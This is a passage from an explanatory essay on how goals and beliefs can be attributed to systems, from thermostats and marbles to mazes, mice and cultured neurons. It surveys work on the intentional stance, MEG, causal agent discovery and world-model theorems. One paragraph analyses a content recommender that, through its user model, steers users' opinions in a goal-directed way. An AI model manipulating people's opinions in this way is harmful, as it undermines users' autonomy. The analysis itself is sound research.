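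The condition still rules out some interpretations. If the same input can take a machine from one state to either of two others, those two states have to stand for the same belief, because Bayes's rule allows only one updated belief. Suppose the clerk who copies thermometer readings into a notebook writes only "warm" or "cold". If he never makes a mistake, we can interpret each entry as a certain belief about the weather. If he occasionally writes the wrong word, even once in a million readings, both entries can follow the same reading, so they have to stand for the same belief. The only interpretation left is one in which the readings never change that belief. The condition seems far too strict for real brains, and Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar one exists for approximate inference.

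Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only clues to the state of the world. Each state of the machine now also produces an output. The interpretation has to supply a reward as well as beliefs, and each output has to be the best action given the belief that the state stands for. They show such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output changes when the number passes 0.1188.

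Suppose the counter raises a flag whenever the count is 2 or more. With the first pair of coins, this policy is best if the machine gets 1 for raising the flag when the first coin is in use, loses 3 for raising it when the second is, and gets nothing for leaving it down. The expected reward for raising the flag is then $0.8-0.6=0.2$ at a count of 2 and $-1/3$ at a count of 1. With the second pair of coins, the same policy is best if the machine loses 5 instead of 3 for a false alarm. So the machine could have less certain beliefs and a smaller penalty for false alarms, or more certain beliefs and a larger penalty.

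### Every system has an interpretation

Many observers can't see inside the system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) try to formalise something like Dennett's intentional stance using only inputs and outputs. They assume the observer knows the system's whole policy.

She then looks for an imaginary environment in which this policy would be optimal. The environment takes the system's actions and returns sensory inputs. At each step it also produces a signal, hidden from the system, that indicates whether the system has succeeded. The system's goal is for the signal to indicate success at least once, and a policy is optimal if no other policy makes this more likely. If the policy is optimal for some environment, the system can consistently be treated as an ideally rational agent that believes it lives there and wants to succeed, so the environment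 represents both its beliefs and its goal.

With this much freedom, every system has an interpretation. In an environment where no policy can succeed, all policies are equally good, so we can interpret any system as acting rationally on the belief that it cannot succeed.

We could try to exclude such cases by requiring the policy to be *uniquely* optimal, so that the beliefs and goal together predict exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

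A random policy is not uniquely best. If a policy tosses a coin between two plans, its probability of success is the average of theirs, and at least one of the plans must do at least as well as that average.

For the other direction, the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that any deterministic policy is uniquely best in some environment. The proof constructs an environment that sends random inputs and has a 3/4 chance of producing success at each step, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy says. After a single departure, success is no longer possible. A system that follows the policy has a $(1/4)^n$ chance of not having succeeded after $n$ steps, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of failing, and even a tiny chance is enough to make it worse than the original. If it first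 departs on the tenth step, that chance is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million.

On this account, a stopped clock that always shows twelve minutes past four is a perfectly rational agent that believes showing any other time would forfeit its only goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would ever be useful for a real agent. But they point out that the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by a special feature of optimal behaviour, because behaviour only has to be deterministic to be uniquely optimal for something.

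### Acting as though nothing has worked yet

If these attributed states are like beliefs, they should change sensibly as the system learns. McGregor and colleagues show that they do, though with a complication.

In an everyday version of one of their examples, a man needs to get a message to his sister. He has sent an email and thinks there is a 90% chance that she has read it. If she has, she is at her computer and a second email would reach her too. If she hasn't, she is away from it and he can reach her only by telephone. He should telephone, because a second email would reach her only if she had already read the first and didn't need another.

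An observer might conclude from the telephone call that he is sure the email failed. In the formal result, an optimal agent acts as if it had updated both on its observations and on not having succeeded yet, even when it has probably already succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering* because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence. In an example from the companion paper, an agent that updated only on its observations would estimate its chance of success at 15/16 if it abandoned its optimal policy and 13/16 if it kept it.

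The observer can instead assume that the man updates his beliefs in the ordinary Bayesian way but has a slightly different goal. If only the first success counts towards that goal, he can believe that his email probably arrived and still see no point in sending another. His behaviour is the same under both descriptions, so the observer can't tell from it whether he has an odd belief or a more precise goal.

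### A prior for every sensible rule

McGregor and colleagues compare their results with the *complete class theorems* of statistics, one of which Abraham Wald published in 1947. These theorems are about making decisions when some fact is uncertain. A decision rule is *dominated* if another rule does at least as well whatever the fact turns out to be, and better in at least one case. Roughly, the theorems show that every undominated rule is the best rule for a Bayesian with some *prior*, a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence.

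A doctor has to decide which patients to scan for a tumour. Every rule she could follow has two scores, the average harm to patients with tumours and the average harm to patients without. If she can choose between rules at random, the possible pairs of scores fill a region of the plane without dents or holes. A rule is undominated if no other rule lowers one score without raising the other. An undominated rule's scores lie on the region's lower left edge, so we can draw a straight line that touches the region there and has the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the odds on a tumour at which the rule does the least harm on average.

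But those odds are only as good as our assumptions about harm. Let $w(\theta)$ be the doctor's prior probability for the fact $\theta$, and $L(\theta,a)$ her loss from action $a$. When she sees the symptoms $x$, she minimises

$$\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,a).$$

Only the product of a doctor's prior and loss affects her decisions. Suppose she orders a scan whenever the symptoms are at least 50 times as likely with a tumour as without. This rule is right if the odds on a tumour are 1 to 100 before she sees the symptoms, and missing one is twice as bad as a needless scan. It is also right if the odds are 1 to 1,000 and missing one is 20 times as bad. So we can't tell from her decisions whether she thinks tumours are more common or thinks missing one is worse.

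If we assume that missed tumours and needless scans are both bad, the theorems do rule out scanning only the patients with the *weakest* symptoms, because that rule is dominated. Without that assumption, a doctor who followed it could be an excellent Bayesian who wants to miss tumours, which is the same case as Armstrong and Mindermann's minimiser. McGregor and colleagues also treat the comparison as loose, because their framework has no obvious counterpart to the unknown fact. Their observer may attribute almost any view of how the world works, whereas we assumed that the doctor knows how likely the symptoms are.

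### Limits, origins and internals

These results apply to an observer who knows only what the system does and who considers every possible belief and planner. She might do better if she knew more or could rule out some beliefs or planners.

One possibility is to take into account the limits on the system's memory and computing power, since these can change which policies are best. The companion paper describes an absent-minded driver who has to take the second exit from a motorway with endless identical exits, but can't remember whether she has passed any. If she drives past each exit with probability $q$, she succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$, which is highest, at 1/4, when she tosses a fair coin at each exit. Among drivers without memory, a random policy is therefore uniquely best. But the interpretation no longer updates properly, because once she has passed the first exit, the best policy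 for a driver without memory is to take the next one for certain, and she keeps tossing coins.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality will help exclude the useless interpretations. But limiting the system's policies can't do this alone. If the stopped clock's policy beats every other policy in its imaginary environment, it still beats the others when fewer policies are available. The observer would also have to limit the beliefs she is willing to attribute.

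She might also know where the system came from. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a designer's intentions or natural selection could decide between interpretations that fit the dynamics equally well. If the counter's manual describes the two coins, that settles the interpretation for most purposes, much as the engineer's intentions did for the thermostat. Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent ignores how the system arose, and they contrast it with a definition by Kenton and colleagues that takes this into account.

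This is harder with people. Some researchers hope to explain human biases as a good use of limited computing power in our ancestors' environment, which would tell us a lot about the human planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they consider certainly false. For example, a celibate monk may have exactly the life he wants even though he has no descendants.

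The last option is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

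If Alice were a program, we could read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The first wants money and the second wants Bob, as long as the variable called "probability of winning" really holds that probability. If it held the probability of *losing*, the second program would want money too.

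An experimenter could check by changing Bob's behaviour and seeing whether the number rises or falls. This would show what affects the number, which nobody could learn just from watching Alice call. It may still not show how strongly she believes it, since the counter responded correctly under both interpretations. If Alice were human, someone would first have to work out what in her brain corresponds to the variables, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

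## What makes one goal attribution better than another?

A good goal attribution must do more than fit the behaviour, because even a stopped clock can count as a perfectly rational agent. Researchers also ask whether the goal predicts the behaviour better than a mechanical description would, whether the system reaches the goal despite disturbances, whether it would act differently if its actions had different consequences, and whether its success implies a model of its surroundings. The answers can conflict, even for a system as simple as a thermostat.

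### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a contest between two families of hypotheses. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that gives the system's output for each input, such as "switch on below 20°C". An *agent* hypothesis is a goal, from which the observer works out what a system with that goal would do, allowing for some mistakes. She starts with even odds between the families. If the system has received inputs $x$ and produced outputs $y$, Bayes's rule gives

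$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $M_g(y\mid x)$ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses assigned to the system's outputs, and $M_d(y\mid x)$ is the same average for the devices. A family with many hypotheses has to divide its prior weight among them. Comparing the two averages also compares how well each family compresses the outputs, because an observer who assigned the outputs a probability of $p$ can describe them in about $-\log_2 p$ bits.

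Orseau and colleagues try this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with an unknown error rate. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds favour a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it goes straight to a balloon, the odds favour an agent by about 900 to one.

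In another trial, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds favor the agent descriptions by about 100,000 to one. This inefficient trip is therefore better evidence of a goal than the perfect one. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

The method identifies the better of two descriptions, but they can both be bad. When the triangle moves at random for 100 steps, the method favors the devices by about 12 to one, yet both families predict these moves slightly worse than guessing uniformly among the four directions.

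The marble in the bowl is clearly a device by this standard. "It wants to be at the bottom" doesn't predict that the marble will roll past the bottom and up the far side, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path. The thermostat is on a "knife edge", as Orseau and colleagues put it, because the rule and the goal are about equally simple and predict the same thing. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is at the other extreme. It can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the current position. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, which is far more complex than "it wants to win".

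The result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one trial, the triangle heads for a balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. The evidence favors the devices by about a trillion to one if an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, but it favors the agents by an even larger margin if an agent may occasionally change goals.

The comparison also depends on the observer's language. If she allows every computer program as a device, one of those programs is a planner with the goal written into it, which is longer than the agent hypothesis only by the length of the planner. If the shortest planner takes 2,000 bits, no behaviour, however purposeful, can make the agent description more than 2,000 bits shorter than the device description. An observer whose programming language has a planner built in would find almost no difference between the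 two descriptions. Penalising slow programs causes the opposite problem, because the agent hypotheses aren't penalised for the time spent planning, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal to compensate, which seems rather arbitrary.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so a method that considers only the rock's behaviour may count it as an agent. The paper also points out that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour can already be described in one bit, so attributing a goal to it cannot shorten the description.

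### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the contest with a score. Inverse reinforcement learning asks *which* goal a system has, and they ask *how well* a given goal predicts what it does. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate utility function $U$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{m}\ \mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln m(D\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

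The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. Each decision has $|D|$ options, and $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it decides. The maximum is over a set of model policies $m$. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it, so it includes models of incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. MEG therefore measures how much the best forecast based on the goal $U$ improves on a uniform guess about the system's behaviour.

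For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Let $U$ be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, so

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U=0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.50+0.69=0.19.$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score $\ln2\approx0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score zero. We can also read the score as a measure of evidence. Twenty trials with the 80% mouse would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over pure chance by about 47 to one.

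MEG doesn't change if we double the utilities or add a constant to them. It is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. It is also *unsigned*, so a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

The score depends on the candidate goal. If there is also water on one side, in a position unrelated to the cheese, the same mouse scores 0.19 for cheese and zero for water. When nobody knows the right candidate, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, so widening the class never lowers the score. If the class includes utilities over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the trivial interpretation again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring a system only on variables other than its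 actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

Their experiments show how much the score depends on the candidate goal. An agent crosses a windy grid to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. Measured against the reward the experimenters had written, the optimal policy scored 37.8 with one goal square and 16.8 with three. More policies succeed at the easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the goal. But when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one the experimenters had written explained its behaviour better.

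MEG can also give low scores to agents that make the wrong sort of mistake. Some policies in the experiments were optimal except that they acted at random a tenth of the time. They scored only 2.4 for the reward they were built for, and 26.1 for the best utility function the search could find. This is probably because MEG's model policies rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of utility, whereas these policies made mistakes regardless of the loss, like the rat that stumbles into the wrong passage whether or not there is a cat in it.

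MEG also cannot distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only through which square it is in, its score for reaching squares is at least as high as its score for getting cheese. Similarly, an agent with a goal for next week will look at least as goal-directed about what happens tomorrow.

What if the mouse wants cheese but can't smell it? It would score zero. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give this as a general problem for behavioural measures, since a system that keeps failing may lack the ability and not the goal. (They have tried to get round it by looking inside language models.)

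*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is true if "objectively" means without choosing variables or candidate goals, and MacDermott and colleagues more or less concede it when they say that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides. But two observers who choose the same variables and candidates will calculate the same score. A more practical worry is that MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. The thermostat scores close to the maximum for keeping the room near 20°C, because its switch almost always does the best thing for the next minute's temperature. So does the rewired thermostat, whose switch almost always does the worst thing. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a mechanical rule, which is a much stronger alternative.

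### Reaching the end despite disturbance

Philosophers of biology have described goal-directed behaviour by two features that don't depend on anyone's ability to predict it. *Persistence* means a system returns to its course after something pushes it off. *Plasticity* means it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. A migrating bird has both, since it corrects for a crosswind and would still arrive if it set out from the next valley.

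The marble also has both, within limits, since it returns to the bottom when flicked and can get there from anywhere on the side of the bowl. To exclude such physical systems, the philosopher Ernest Nagel added that the disturbance and the correction must be independent of each other under the laws of nature. The marble fails this condition because its displacement determines the force that pulls it back. The thermostat passes because a room can be at 15°C with the heater off, and only the thermostat links the heater to the room's temperature.

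Nagel's condition depends on what we treat as fixed. Given the thermostat's wiring, the temperature determines the heater's state just as strictly as the displacement determines the force. If we can vary the wiring, we should also be able to vary the bowl, and turning it upside down makes the same displacement produce a force in the opposite direction. The condition works only if we already regard the wiring as part of the system's organisation and the shape of the bowl as part of the background.

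The AI researcher Alex Flint gave a similar definition in 2020, without the condition about independence. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that moves predictably from a large set of starting configurations, called its basin, into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't rely on beliefs, utilities or decisions, so it is easy to apply to trees and bacteria.

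This measure is also easy to apply to the marble. Suppose the bowl is 20 centimetres across and the marble always ends up within a millimetre of the bottom. If we count only positions and treat the bowl as flat, the target is one ten-thousandth of the basin, a reduction of about 13 bits. A thermostat that brings any temperature between 0 and 32°C into a band one degree wide achieves 5 bits. The marble is therefore a better optimiser than the thermostat by this measure, which is also the natural way to quantify Samengo's criterion of falling entropy.

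We can try to rescue the definition by counting the *kinds* of disturbance that a system survives. The marble copes with pushes, but not with a ridge in the bowl. The rat in the barn copes with pushes, blocked passages, darkness and probably a missing whisker. This correctly ranks the rat above the marble, but there is no natural list of disturbances to count. The marble also copes with red light, blue light and music, which shouldn't count in its favour because they don't affect whether rolling downhill gets it to the bottom. We should therefore count only disturbances that change what the system has to do.

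Kenton and colleagues make the related criticism that Flint's definition leaves open which part of the optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also proposes looking for redirectability, roughly the possibility of giving the system a different target. Kenton and colleagues reply that changing almost any part of a system will change where it ends up. For example, moving the bowl redirects the marble.

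### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock in the pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

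In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The two probabilities change places. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has learned about the new ice, will start choosing left. A mouse that turns right out of habit will carry on turning right.

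To learn why the mouse chose right, the experimenter has to change the mechanism and leave the change in place for many trials, so that the mouse can find out about it. Shoving the mouse to the left on a single trial would not help.

She needs two further experiments. In the first, she breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for instance by giving it cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. This experiment distinguishes means from ends, which MEG could not do. In the second, she makes the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. If the mouse still changes direction when she moves the cheese, it isn't doing so for the sake of the consequences, and perhaps the smell just pulls it to one side.

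This last experiment excludes the marble. Tilting the bowl changes where the marble goes, but it would do so even if the marble's movement had no further effect.

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm. For every pair of variables, the experimenter varies one and checks whether the other responds, while holding all the remaining variables fixed. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm correctly identifies the decisions and goals in the system, under strong assumptions. The agent must choose optimally under every change and always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

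Watching for longer would not help her tell the two explanations apart. With the original ice, the mouse that wants cheese and the mouse that turns right out of habit both choose right on every trial and get the cheese 70% of the time, however many trials she watches. Natural variation in the conditions may not help either. Suppose the cheese is usually on the left in winter, and the mouse usually turns left in winter. It may be following the cheese, or it may be avoiding a cold draught that comes from the right. To find out, she has to move the cheese in summer, when there is no draught.

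The same reasoning can correct an informal judgement about an AI system. To stop a content recommender from manipulating its users' opinions, some researchers proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. They argued that this would remove its incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people's opinions responded differently to what they read. If the developers fit the user model to past clicks, as is common, both the model and the recommendations would change. The recommender therefore adapts to how people change their minds, so on this test its influence on their opinions is directed at a goal.

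Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it. A rat that sticks to its old route after a change may have no goal, or it may not have noticed the change. Even a positive result depends on the observer's choice of variables. If she forgets to record the cheese, the algorithm will identify the mouse's goal as being in a certain square. And if a robot and a person have exactly the same goal, the algorithm attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

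MacDermott and colleagues also object that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes something a mechanism. A modeler can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as part of the mechanism that determines what happens when the mouse turns right. The two models are essentially the same, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the second.

Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because once training ends it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. They count the training process and the policy together as an agent, because training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects. But suppose the finished policy receives a written description of the change as one of its inputs, and acts accordingly. The policy is still the same, but its actions have changed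 because their effects did. Whether this counts as adapting or as responding to an input seems to depend on how the observer draws the causal diagram.

### What success requires

If a system keeps succeeding when its surroundings change, it seems it must in some sense know how they work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this precise. In Levine's presentation of the theorem, an observer who knows the agent's utility function tests the agent under many interventions. Some replace the value of a variable in the environment, and others hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which intervention is in force. If its expected utility is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its utility. The error shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, and if $\delta=0$,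 the choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities exactly, apart from some rare coincidences.

The proof infers an agent's probabilities from the points at which its choices switch. Suppose a rat can take a small pellet from a nearby box or go to a far box that may contain grain, and we know that the pellet is worth 0.3 to the rat and the grain is worth 1. Let $x$ be the probability the rat assigns to the far box containing grain. The experimenter empties the far box with probability $1-\alpha$, and we assume that the rat somehow knows this. Going to the far box is then worth $\alpha x$. If the rat prefers the far box when $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and the pellet when it is below, then $0.5x=0.3$, so $x=0.6$. The full proof repeats this for one probability after another.

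The estimate is less precise if the rat is slightly careless. A rat that tolerates a loss of up to 0.03 might switch anywhere between $\alpha=0.45$ and $\alpha=0.55$, so our estimate of $x$ could fall between 0.55 and 0.67.

The calculation depends on knowing what the pellet is worth to the rat. If it were worth 0.45, the same switch at $\alpha=0.5$ would mean $x=0.9$. So the theorem doesn't avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about inferring everything from behaviour, because it recovers the agent's beliefs only if someone supplies the goal. It also covers only decisions that don't change the variables the utility depends on, so it wouldn't apply if the rat could move the grain.

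*General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens, Everitt, Abel and Alexis Bellot, covers agents whose actions do change the world and who can pursue many different multi-step goals. Levine reports that such an agent's policy alone determines the environment's transition probabilities. If the goals consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the error in each probability is of order $1/\sqrt n$, even for agents that usually fail.

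An example shows where the square root comes from. A lever produces grain with probability 0.6. An agent knows it will pull the lever $n$ times, and chooses whether to aim for at most $k$ grains or for more than $k$. A competent agent changes its choice when $k$ is near $0.6n$, so we can estimate the probability by dividing the value of $k$ at which it switches by $n$. A mediocre agent chooses correctly only when one target is clearly easier. The fraction of pulls that produce grain typically differs from 0.6 by $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/n}$, which is about 0.05 for 100 pulls and 0.005 for 10,000. The range of $k/n$ in which the choice is difficult therefore narrows as $n$ grows, so even a mediocre agent's choices reveal the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and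 may act randomly.

The follow-up doesn't reveal what an agent wants either, because the observer tells the agent what to aim for. These theorems therefore give only an indirect criterion for attributing goals. They apply only to systems that succeed under a wide range of changes, which a marble or a thermostat does not, and they imply that any such system behaves as though it had a good model. They don't show how the system stores the model, or whether any part of the system looks like one. "Contain" in the title means only that someone who had the policy could work out the model from it.

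### A thermostat and a table of routes

An engineer has a maze of 10 by 10 squares and a program that finds shortest routes. She runs the program for every starting square and every destination, and records the first step of each route in a table with 9,900 entries. She then throws the program away and builds a robot that looks up its position and destination in the table and takes the step listed there.

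| | Marble | Thermostat | Robot with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a goal predict it better than a mechanical rule? | No | About equally well | Yes |
| Does it reach the same end after a disturbance? | After a push | After a draught | After a push to any square, but not always past a new wall |
| Does it adapt when its actions lead elsewhere? | No | No, unless we include its designer | No, unless we include its designer |
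| Do its choices determine a model of its surroundings? | No | No | Yes, for the original maze |

The robot does best on prediction. Describing its behaviour entry by entry would take about 19,800 bits, at two bits for each direction. Describing it as taking the shortest route to its destination requires only a 180-bit map of the walls and a short program. MEG does not distinguish the robot from one that still has the planning program, because their policies are the same.

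The table also shows what it means for a policy to determine a model. To find out whether there is a wall between two neighbouring squares, we can look up the route from one to the other. If the table gives a direct step, there is no wall. After 180 such lookups, we have a complete map of the maze. The robot has no way to use a map, so when somebody builds a new wall across its route, it keeps walking into it.

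The causal test gives the same result for the robot and the thermostat. Neither adapts by itself, but an engineer who had known about the new wall would have written a different table for the robot, and one who had known about the air conditioner would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This agrees with the view that the torpedo's goal belongs to the navy.

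Whether we should say that the robot is trying to reach its destination depends on what we want to predict. If the maze stays as it is and we only want to know where the robot will be in a minute, the goal is the best description available. The same description will mislead us if we want to know what the robot will do after someone rebuilds the maze. The causal test therefore seems the most informative of the four, because people usually want to know a system's goal in order to predict what it will do in circumstances that nobody has observed.

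An engineer could extend the table to handle the addition or removal of any single wall. This would take about 1.8 million more entries, which would fit easily on a phone. The robot would then pass the causal test for single changes, at least if we count looking at the current layout as learning about the change. But each of the 180 gaps between neighbouring squares can be open or closed, so there are about $10^{54}$ possible layouts, and a table that covered them all would need more entries than the Earth has atoms. If a robot of ordinary size finds its way through any maze we build, it must be working out its routes from something more compact than a list. An observer who knew the robot's behaviour but not its size could not draw this conclusion.

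## What have experiments found when they inferred a system's objective?

The engineer knew exactly what was in her robot's table, but researchers who study a dish of neurons, a worm or a language model have to estimate the system's behaviour from recordings. They also have to assume a model of how the system turns an objective into behaviour. Some objective will nearly always fit the recordings, so the more informative studies also predict what the system will do later, or after someone changes something.

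### From a neuron's equation to a belief

Isomura and Friston (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Neural Networks to Characterize Their Cost Functions*, start from the dynamics and work back to an objective. In a simplified version of their model, $x$ is a neuron's firing rate on a scale from 0 to 1, and $I$ is its total input, including a term for its firing threshold. The rate changes as

$$\dot x=-\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+I.$$

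Integrating the right-hand side over $x$ and reversing the sign gives

$$L(x)=x\ln x+(1-x)\ln(1-x)-Ix.$$

The neuron moves downhill on $L$ until $x=1/(1+e^{-I})$. This is not yet much of a discovery, since an equation with one variable always has such a function. But $L$ also has a second interpretation. Suppose a Bayesian wants to know whether some hidden source is on. Her prior probability for "on" is $D$, she observes $o$, and $x$ is her current belief. Apart from a constant, her variational free energy is

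$$x\ln x+(1-x)\ln(1-x)-x\left[\ln\frac{P(o\mid\text{on})}{P(o\mid\text{off})}+\ln\frac{D}{1-D}\right].$$

This is the same function as $L$ if the neuron's input equals the bracketed term, which is the log evidence plus the log prior odds. We can then read firing at 75% of the neuron's maximum as a 75% probability that the source is on.

The complete class theorems already suggested that some Bayesian interpretation would exist. Isomura and Friston identify the one that corresponds to this cost, and show that the network's activity and the changes in its connections both descend the same function. In their interpretation, the connections encode the evidence and the firing threshold encodes the prior. Making neurons more excitable should therefore make them behave as if they expected the source to be on.

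### Cultured neurons

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested this on cortical cells from rat embryos. They grew about half a million cells on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources, each on or off at random, determined which of 32 electrodes pulsed. Half of these electrodes copied source 1 three-quarters of the time and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. An electrode in the first group therefore pulsed on 87.5% of the occasions when source 1 was on and on 12.5% of those when it was off.

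The cells received one pattern per second for about four minutes, then rested for another four. The experimenters repeated the same sequence 100 times over about 14 hours. Some neurons gradually came to respond mainly to source 1 and others to source 2. A drug that blocks one kind of plasticity weakened this change.

*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had already compared such cultures with an ideal Bayesian observer. In the 2023 study, Isomura and colleagues estimated each culture's connections and prior from the first ten sessions, then ran the model forward to session 100 without using any more recordings. The predicted connection strengths were within 4% of the estimated ones, and they report predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in the last session.

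The 4% error is less impressive than it sounds. Isomura and colleagues didn't measure the synapses directly. They calculated the "estimated" strengths from the recorded responses, using the same formula that the forecast applies to its predicted responses, and the result of this formula changes little with learning. Suppose that by the end of training the neurons for source 1 respond at 0.6 when it is on and 0.4 when it is off. I calculate that a forecast in which the culture learned nothing would have an error of only about 1.2%. So we can't judge the 4% without knowing how much the cultures changed. Isomura and colleagues also used averages over all 100 sessions to decide which electrodes preferred which source, so the forecast used some information from the later data.

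The drug experiments tested the claim about priors. Bicuculline raised the average response from 3.0 spikes per pulse to 3.7, and diazepam (Valium) lowered it to 2.3. In simulations, the network learned to separate the sources when its prior was 0.5, the true frequency, but not when it was 0.8 or 0.2. Cultures given either drug also became much less selective.

The single neuron shows how this could happen. If the evidence favours "on" by 3 to 1, the neuron's response is 75% with a prior of 0.5, 92% with a prior of 0.8, and 43% with a prior of 0.2. A high prior can make the neuron respond strongly to nearly everything, and its response is then a poor guide to which connections should grow.

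But most theories of learning would probably predict that a network learns badly when a drug makes it too excitable or not excitable enough. A sharper test would turn the sources on 80% of the time. If excitability encodes the prior, the cultures on bicuculline should then learn better than the untreated ones.

### Did the principle pass the test, or the model?

Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they tested a forecast. But the forecast came from a particular model with a single layer of neurons and a particular learning rule. If it had failed, a defender could have blamed the single layer rather than the principle. Someone could also have made the same forecast by writing down $L$ and following its gradient downhill, without knowing about free energy.

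The one real constraint the principle adds is that activity and plasticity must descend the same function. To test that, we would have to compare the forecast with one from a learning rule that breaks the constraint. Isomura and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which simple "cells that fire together wire together" rules fail to separate the sources, but they do not compare such a rule's forecasts with the recordings.

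The experimenters changed how the two sources were mixed. In four experiments each electrode copied only one source, and in another four every electrode copied both equally. The connections followed the new free energy landscape in each case, and free energy fell faster when the sources were unmixed. This is reasonable evidence that the model applies to more than one kind of input, although the experimenters estimated its parameters separately for each culture.

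The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform Bayesian inference. Even if that is right, the study provides little evidence about goals, because the cells could not affect which pulses came next and so had no way to pursue one outcome over another.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

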